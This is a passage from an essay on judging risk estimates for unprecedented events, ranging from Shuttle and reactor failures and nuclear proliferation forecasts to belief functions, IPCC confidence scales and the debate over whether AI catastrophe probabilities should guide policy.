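$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^k e^{-n(p_1-p_2)}$$

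Two losses in 135 flights favour the engineers' figure over the management's by a factor of about 260,000. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Feynman collected the estimates after Challenger, and the engineers may have raised theirs in response. But if we leave out the first 25 flights, up to and including Challenger, the one loss in the remaining 110 still favours the engineers by a factor of more than 300. Two losses were therefore enough to discredit the management's figure but not to refine the engineers', since a risk of 1 in 50 fits the record as well as 1 in 100 does.

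Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest risk model and everything the agency had learned in 30 years of flying to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme. Benjamin and colleagues report that the result for the first flight was 1 in 12. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell mostly in steps after the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

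If the risk was about 1 in 12 at first, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. Such a run is quite possible, but the recalculated figure comes from a model, not a measurement, and the analysts who built the model already knew how both Shuttles had been lost. The flights can't show whether 1 in 12 or 1 in 100 is closer to the truth, because one loss in the first 25 is only about 1.3 times as likely at the higher risk.

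Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove the hindsight by leaving out of the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. For Challenger's last flight, they concluded that the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. Williams, Ross and Nieberding report in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that risk studies made several years after the Challenger accident still gave failure probabilities many times lower than the recalculated ones. They attribute much of this difference to analysts who concentrated on hardware and left out human causes.

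NASA also had near misses before Challenger but misread them. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut to a full radius, officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the engineers did not understand how the seals were behaving. Near misses can improve a risk estimate only if people are willing to treat them as evidence of a problem.

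### Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and borders

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested judgements about governments rather than machines such as reactors and the Shuttle. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also judged whether various national borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all these forecasts.

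In 1988, four of the 13 forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons or proliferation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 specialised in those subjects and nine in border disputes and secession. The other forecasters on each subject were well-educated generalists. The table compares the forecasters' average Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of a rule that always gives change a probability of zero.

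| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, but forecasts for 25 years ahead were still better than assuming no change. The specialists on proliferation were also more accurate than the generalists. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists did not achieve this by predicting change too readily. When they gave a change a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for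 the generalists.

Specialists on borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind building a bomb is better understood than the politics behind a secession. This fits Rae and Alexander's view that expertise helps most where people understand the causes, but one success and one failure are too few to confirm it.

The study's evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of forecasts. Only three countries on the proliferation lists changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues found a clear difference between specialists and generalists across 126 combinations of country and period, but these combinations overlap. North Korea's test, for example, counts for the 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and for both the 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997. The specialists may have understood proliferation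 better in general, or they may only have known more about South Asia and North Korea.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule that allowed about a minute for each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a change had a 3% chance had to round it to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting, and the results cover only one period of history. They find it surprising that they found anything worth publishing.

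Still, these forecasts provide a test of long-range accuracy, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could not yet provide. They show that some people can make useful judgements about events 25 years away, at least on a favourable subject. They are much weaker evidence about judgements of catastrophes. For example, another question from 1997 asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% and the generalists 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but this outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely on their estimate as on the generalists'.

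Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. They say nobody can know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times lower. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. The specialists' better record doesn't help with the longer forecasts either, because both groups put the chance of nuclear war at about 30% over 50 years and about 40% over 100.

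### When repairs change the risk

Estimates can also be hard to check because people act on them. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with certain valves contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors it studied. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it. If the repair worked, the later record is better than the estimate implied, even if the estimate was accurate. A critic who saw only the later record might conclude that the team had exaggerated the risk.

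Accidents prompt repairs too. The redesign after Challenger cut the recalculated risk by about 40%, so flights after 1986 tested a different machine from the one first assessed. Changes can also add risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris struck the vehicle in flight, and the recalculated risk rose by about 80%. A fair comparison therefore needs a record of what people changed and when, as well as a count of accidents.

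### Cases remembered because they failed

People remember NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 because two Shuttles were lost, while few people go back to estimates about machines that worked. Suppose that analysts correctly give each of 100 independent projects a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If one project fails, anyone who studies only that project will find that an expert called it 99% safe. Collecting such cases would make even perfect forecasters look overconfident.

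The remedy is to choose cases without regard to the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues scored the countries that never acquired a bomb as well as the three that did. Benjamin and colleagues did something similar with rockets, which failed in 390 of 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999. They estimated how much of a new rocket's risk came from dangers that its designers did not know about or had underestimated. The total risk at the start was about ten times the risk from known dangers for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were roughly equal for Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

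So analysts do not always underestimate the risk of a new machine by a large factor. Someone correcting an estimate for a new rocket could use these ratios, but would first have to judge whether the rocket is more like the first Soyuz or the first Delta.

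## How to report and use an estimate that cannot be validated

An analyst who has corrected an estimate as far as past cases allow must then report it to the people who will act on it. She can give a single probability, a range, or a probability with a separate rating of the evidence behind it, as in climate reports. She can also use three numbers: one for the evidence that the event will happen, one for the evidence that it won't, and one for her ignorance.

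*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026, Center for Security and Emerging Technology) gives an example simple enough to compare all four. Someone is about to roll a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

| Form of report | Report on the chance of a star |
|---|---|
| Single probability | 1/3, the proportion among the sides we have seen |
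| Range | 1/6 to 4/6 |
| Probability with a rating | 1/3, based on weak evidence |
| Belief function | 1/6 for a star, 2/6 against, 3/6 unknown |

Lohn writes the last report as a triplet $[C,N,I]$, where $C$ is the evidence for the event, $N$ the evidence against it and $I$ the ignorance, and the three add up to 1. He calls $C$ the Belief in a star, here 1/6. This is a technical term for the strength of the evidence, not the price that someone would pay for a bet. The Plausibility of a star is whatever the evidence against it leaves open:

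$$C+I=1-N=\frac{4}{6}$$

If we had seen all six sides, $I$ would be zero, and Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number.

### Two experts who both say 25%

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn uses

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

which gives 1/3 for the die. Two experts who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% could then have very different triplets. One might have $[0.25, 0.75, 0]$. She thinks she knows everything relevant, and for her the Plausibility of a catastrophe is also 25%. The other might have $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$. He has hardly any evidence either way, and for him the Plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both cannot tell them apart.

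The same probability follows only if the missing evidence would resemble the evidence so far. For the second expert, that means judging 99.6% of the case by the other 0.4%. If he instead split his ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, his probability would be 49.9%. Lohn elsewhere uses the triplet $[0.15, 0, 0.85]$ for an expert with some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. The formula fails for this triplet because it gives a probability of 100%.

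Triplets can still help to locate a disagreement. Lohn discusses a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. If the sceptics' triplet were $[0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]$ and the worried group's were $[0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]$, they would agree exactly on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only on the evidence against it. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility. The participants' reasons suggest that they disagreed about both kinds of evidence, since the worried group pointed out that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. To find out where experts disagree, Lohn recommends asking them how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not, as well as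 asking for the probability.

Combining the answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn combines their answers with two rules. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| Treatment of each expert's remaining 85% or 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
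|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The combined Belief differs by a factor of more than ten, although the experts' statements are the same. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, so each expert counts as a separate reason to doubt a catastrophe, and 15% and 20% can combine to about 4%. Lohn suggests a kind of average instead for experts who have read the same articles, as many who judge AI risk probably have.

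### Why a bet depends on the unseen sides

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, have a simple reply to belief functions: anyone who has to choose must still weigh the unseen sides. Let $s$ be the probability that any one unseen side has a star. Then

$$P(\text{star})=\frac{1+3s}{6}$$

Suppose a bet costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the die shows a star. The bet loses 23 cents on average if all the unseen sides are blank, and gains 27 cents if they all have stars. It is worth taking if $s$ is above about 0.47. Someone who expects the unseen sides to be like the seen ones ($s=1/3$) should refuse it, while someone who gives each unseen side a 50% chance of a star ($s=1/2$) should accept. Both assumptions about the unseen sides are compatible with the triplet $[1/6, 2/6, 3/6]$.

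Always assuming the worst avoids the need to choose a value for $s$, but it can lead a person to refuse a certain profit. The worst case for a bet on a star is that the unseen sides are all blank, and for a bet against a star it is that they all have stars. If she is offered both bets, one after the other, at 40 cents each, and judges each by its own worst case, she will refuse both. Together they cost 80 cents and are certain to pay $1. She could avoid this mistake by considering the bets together, but only if she knew that both were coming.

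The Bayesian reply shows that a triplet is not enough for a decision, but a triplet can still be useful because a single probability leaves out how much one could learn by looking at another side. Bayesians can express this too by assigning a probability to each possible number of stars on the unseen sides. In a simple case like the die, this distribution conveys everything the triplet does and is also enough to decide how to bet. For an AI catastrophe, nobody has a list of the unknown possibilities, so the distribution would be largely guesswork. Lohn admits that his own numbers are also an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

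A high Plausibility is also easy to misread. An event we know nothing about has a Plausibility of 1, so a high value may only mean that nobody has looked for evidence against it. This matters because Lohn expects that high values could prompt more aggressive policies on AI.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The IPCC keeps probability and evidence apart without triplets. Its authors follow rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a workshop and not endorsed by the panel, still refers to them. One scale gives words for probabilities:

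| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale, from "very low" to "very high", describes the authors' confidence in a finding. They judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, and combine the two. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to interpret confidence as a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not", which implies a probability of around 50%, when they mean that they do not know.

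Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should give the probability of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give neither a probability nor a confidence level. An author who judged the evidence on human extinction from AI this way would therefore publish no number. This prevents a guess from looking like a measurement, but decision-makers will then have to supply their own number for the risks they know least about.

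The probability scale is also too coarse for tail risks. The Yucca Mountain panel's estimate of 1.7 in 100 million a year and a risk of 1 in 200 are both "exceptionally unlikely", though the second is about 300,000 times the first. Mastrandrea and colleagues do prefer figures to words where there is enough information, and they encourage authors to describe the tails because an improbable outcome can have severe effects.

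Confidence ratings also need reasons, and Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each one. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the relevant studies by a stated method. The IPCC workshop paper points to GRADE, a system that checks a body of evidence for five weaknesses: biased studies, inconsistent results, imprecise results, selective publication and indirectness, which means that the studies concern something other than the question at hand. Indirectness is the main weakness of most estimates of unprecedented events. For example, eruptions are indirect evidence about a magma dike cutting through a repository, and scores in hacking competitions are indirect evidence about real attacks.

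### Two decisions by American presidents

"Low confidence" can mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish three:

- how reliable the available evidence is, as opposed to the analyst's prior assumptions;
- how widely reasonable people could differ about the probability;
- how much the estimate is likely to change with further study in the time available.

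The IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement correspond roughly to the first two items. Friedman and Zeckhauser use two cases to show that the third can matter most for the timing of a decision.

In 2007 American intelligence analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. But Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that he had only low confidence that such a programme existed, because nobody had found its other parts. Bush decided not to strike, saying that his policy required an imminent threat. The reactor was also years away from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk and the analysts could continue to study it. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

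The probability was lower in the case of Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism team had had a run of recent successes, while he remembered how circumstantial evidence had misled analysts about Iraq's weapons. Obama had first asked for more information. By spring 2011 the analysts had run out of practical ways to get it, and further delay risked alerting the people in the compound, so Obama ordered the raid.

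If probabilities alone had mattered, the presidents would have had more reason to strike al-Kibar than the compound. The two operations also differed in their political risks and what they could achieve, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore ran an experiment with 223 national security officials. Each read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the probability (for example, a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building) and the three kinds of confidence. The table shows how strongly the officials wanted to gather more information first, on a scale from 1 to 7.

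| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officials were noticeably more willing to act when the analysts agreed and expected to learn little more. So they could use the distinctions, at least in the experiment, but it did not test whether doing so would lead to better decisions.

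Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasts of extinction by AI lack reliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely, but they do not assess how much the forecasts could change. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed their minds after months of argument, but that does not rule out larger changes once people have seen more capable AI systems.

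### One threshold and two ranges

An imprecise report can settle a choice. In the earlier example, a measure costs a thousandth of the loss it would certainly prevent, so it pays off on average if the probability of that loss is above 0.1%.

The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament, from 0.25% to 12%, is a very wide range, but all of it lies above 0.1%. A government that trusted it could adopt the measure without knowing which expert was right. For superforecasters, the middle half ran from almost zero to 1%. That range is narrower in percentage points but includes the threshold, so it does not settle the choice. (Half of the participants in each group gave estimates outside these ranges, so even the experts' range is not a limit on what the risk could be.)

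The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If it costs $K$, the loss is $L$ and the measure prevents only a share $e$ of such catastrophes, the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{K}{eL}$$

At $e=1/20$ the threshold rises to 2%. The superforecasters' range is entirely below it and counts against the measure, while the experts' range no longer shows whether the measure is justified. For most proposals on AI nobody knows $e$, and reporting the risk more carefully does not help without it.

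The probability $p$ must also be the risk without the measure. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out in a comment that this is easy to define for asteroids, which approach the earth whatever people do. AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want that, so there is no clear baseline without safety work. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict regulation, a government cannot use her figure to conclude that regulation is unnecessary.

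When a range includes the threshold, a decision-maker can still use its mean. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 0.5%. The mean is 0.059%, so at the original threshold of 0.1% the government should not adopt the measure yet. But if research could reveal which figure is right, there is a 10% chance that it would show the measure to be worth five times its cost. The research is therefore worth up to

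$$0.1\times(5K-K)=0.4K$$

or 40% of the cost of the measure. If the adviser were sure that the risk was 0.059%, the research would be worth nothing. A single probability would be enough for deciding about the measure today, but not for deciding whether to pay for more research.

The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour can be justified without a risk estimate. Better software security, for example, can pay for itself by stopping ordinary criminals. But such policies may be far too little if the risk is 12%.

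### What a state owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to using these estimates in public policy is about legitimacy. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody an explanation because people can ignore the odds, but a state can force people to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The state must be able to explain its reasons to the people it restricts, especially if they bear more of the burden than others. If it relies on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster has to supply that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular companies and researchers because of a speculative risk.

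This is a strong argument against unexplained numbers, but a weaker one against numbers that come with reasons. A regulator that orders a plant to install a third safeguard can show the owner the model, and the owner can dispute its assumption about shared failures. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and say policymakers should ignore averages from surveys that don't publish any. They complain that most of the tournament's published reasoning was speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, but leaving out the numbers would not improve that reasoning.

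Defenders of forecasting reply that people can see disagreements in numbers that they would miss in words. Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally give an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use "optimist" for a probability about a thousand times lower. They conclude that people interpret numbers too differently for the numbers to be useful. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed how far her view was from theirs.

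Numbers can also commit people to later changes of mind. Suppose Farah puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and Georg puts it at 10%. Farah gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down a national power grid within five years, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to 0.5%. Georg gives the attack an 80% chance and would then go up to 12%. For his numbers to be coherent, he must come down to 2% if there is no attack:

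$$0.8\times 12\%+0.2\times 2\%=10\%$$

So within five years either Farah's estimate will rise fiftyfold or Georg's will fall by four fifths. Observers could check whether Farah and Georg had kept to what they said, though neither change would show who was right about the catastrophe.

Stated probabilities also let researchers measure errors across a whole profession. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes a dispute over whether national security officials are overconfident or too cautious. According to The Japan Times' *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 of their assessments and found that the officials tended to be overconfident. Many experts still keep their assessments vague, arguing that precise figures could bias analysts or leaders. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner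 and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that researchers had rarely tested this claim.

These replies support publishing the numbers, but they do not show that a state may restrict people based on them. Even if others can hold a forecaster to account for her predictions about power grids, she may not have a reason for restricting a company that the company should accept.

Another reply is that uncertainty also counts against confident inaction. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable. On this view, policies should do more good than harm whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on the people who want to limit freedom. Their view assumes that a state needs less justification for allowing a danger than for forbidding an activity. Drug regulators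 put the burden on the company, which must show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. People who never agreed to run a risk from AI could ask that AI companies meet the same requirement.

A government can also make the burden of proof explicit in its threshold. It might restrict people only if the expected benefit is at least ten times the cost, which would raise the threshold in the first example from 0.1% to 1%. The AI experts' median of 3% would still justify the measure, but the superforecasters' 0.38% no longer would. The factor of ten would be a political choice for the government to make, not forecasters, and voters could debate it openly.
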